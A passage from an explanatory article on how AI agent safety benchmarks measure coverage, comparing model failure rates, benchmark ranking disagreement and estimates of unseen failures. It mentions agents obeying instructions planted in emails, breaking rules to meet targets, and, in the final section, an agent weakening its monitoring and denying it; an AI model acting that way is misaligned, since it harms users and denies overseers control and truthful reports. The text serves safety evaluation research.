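### What the uncovered rate mixes together

The researchers also tested five stronger models in five Agent-SafetyBench environments. These are the uncovered rates for the best and worst models, in per cent.

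| Environment | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 9.8 | 45.0 |
| Health | 13.4 | 39.8 |
| Travel | 8.0 | 46.4 |
| Social media | 7.6 | 27.8 |
| Bank | 6.6 | 37.2 |

Both models are tested with the same benchmark, which has the same gaps for each, yet Qwen3-32B's average uncovered rate is more than four times GPT-5's. The researchers attribute GPT-5's results to stronger safety training and a better ability to apply the rules to new situations. The uncovered rate therefore depends on both what the benchmark omits and how well an agent follows and generalizes the rules.

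The uncovered rate also depends on whether the agent is competent enough to cause harm. Llama 3.1 8B has much lower uncovered rates on Agent-SafetyBench than GPT-4o-mini, but it is also the weaker model. In a separate test without the rules, Llama completed 56–72% of harmless tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 84–92%. Some of Llama's apparent safety may come from failing before it reaches the dangerous step.

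Another run could distinguish gaps in the benchmark from weaknesses in the agent. For each new case where the agent still acts unsafely, a model or a person would write a rule for that case, and the agent would try again. If the agent now acts safely, the old rules lacked something. If it still acts unsafely, it may be unable to follow the rule, and the case is poor evidence of a gap in the benchmark.

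The method can also miss gaps. A rule derived from one case of a wrong recipient might prevent many other mistakes that the old benchmark never tests. SafeAudit would count those mistakes as covered, but a developer who runs the benchmark without the rules would learn nothing about them.

Models also do most of the auditing, including writing the new cases, writing the rules and judging the runs. The researchers describe automatic checks on the cases but no human review. When they replaced the judge with GPT-4.1, SafeAudit stayed ahead of the plain request in all four environments they checked, but its email result fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, and its lead there halved. Reordering the rules also changed the rates by several points. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

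SafeAudit gives good evidence that one model can find failures that an agent would not have learned to avoid from an existing benchmark's cases. The uncovered rate leaves out any harm that the auditing model also overlooks.

### When benchmarks disagree

Benchmarks that cover the relevant harms well might be expected to rank models in a similar order. Li and colleagues checked this with twelve models and four benchmarks: AgentHarm; AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test prompt injection; and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a target.

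Kendall's *W* measures agreement between rankings and is 1 when they are all identical. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average. For the eleven models with complete data, *W* was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), so there was no sign of agreement.

*W* is below the random average because some rankings run in opposite directions. Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the eleven models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, where it failed 74% and 67% of the time, but the safest on AgentDojo, where it failed 40% of the time. GPT-5.4 failed 4% of the time on AgentHarm and 100% on AgentDojo. Much of the disagreement comes from AgentDojo. Recalculating *W* from the published, rounded scores gives about 0.15, and reversing the AgentDojo ranking alone would raise it to about 0.45.

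Two developers using different benchmarks from this group could easily pick different "safest" models. But the disagreement doesn't show that any of the four benchmarks has gaps, because they cover three kinds of risk, and even complete tests of different risks could rank models differently. For example, an agent that refuses criminal requests may still obey instructions planted in an email.

The two prompt-injection benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, are a more useful comparison. Ten of the eleven models had no failures on InjecAgent, even in its harder setting, but the same ten failed 50–100% of the time on AgentDojo. Anyone who relied on InjecAgent alone would conclude that these models resist prompt injection. Because ten models tied at zero, the results can't show whether the two benchmarks would rank them alike, but they do show that tests with the same label can differ widely in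 what they detect.

The experiment is also small. AgentHarm and InjecAgent had 50 cases per model, so a measured failure rate of 6% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 2% to 16%, and much of the order among similar models is due to chance. With eleven models, *W* would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could miss moderate agreement. GPT-5.4 also judged the AgentHarm runs, including its own, and tied for the best score.

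Even perfect agreement among the four benchmarks' rankings would not have shown that the benchmarks were complete. If none of them tested for lost safety instructions, comparing their rankings would not reveal the omission.

### New failures in real use

Records of agents at work may reveal harms that no list includes. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, ask how likely the next session is to contain a previously unseen kind of failure. The classic Good–Turing estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 8 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 0.8%.

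A developer who checks this figure after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than simpler ones based on the Good–Turing estimate.

Their method leaves the developer to define what counts as new. One definition they suggest, which resembles SafeAudit's test, is that a failure is new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. By that definition, the October cases would be new to a developer whose only fix was to check dates before shutting down websites. A benchmark builder could treat every harm on the list as already seen, then count how often real sessions produce a harm that isn't on it.

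OpenAI described a less formal version in July 2026. It built tests from failures it had observed, and found that improving a model on those tests also made the model safer in real use.

The sessions must resemble the agent's future work, or the developer must know how they differ. Someone also has to recognise each failure, which is harder if the agent has weakened its monitoring and denies doing so. The estimate depends on how often failures happen, not how much damage they do, so a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions barely changes the probability, even if it empties the company's account.
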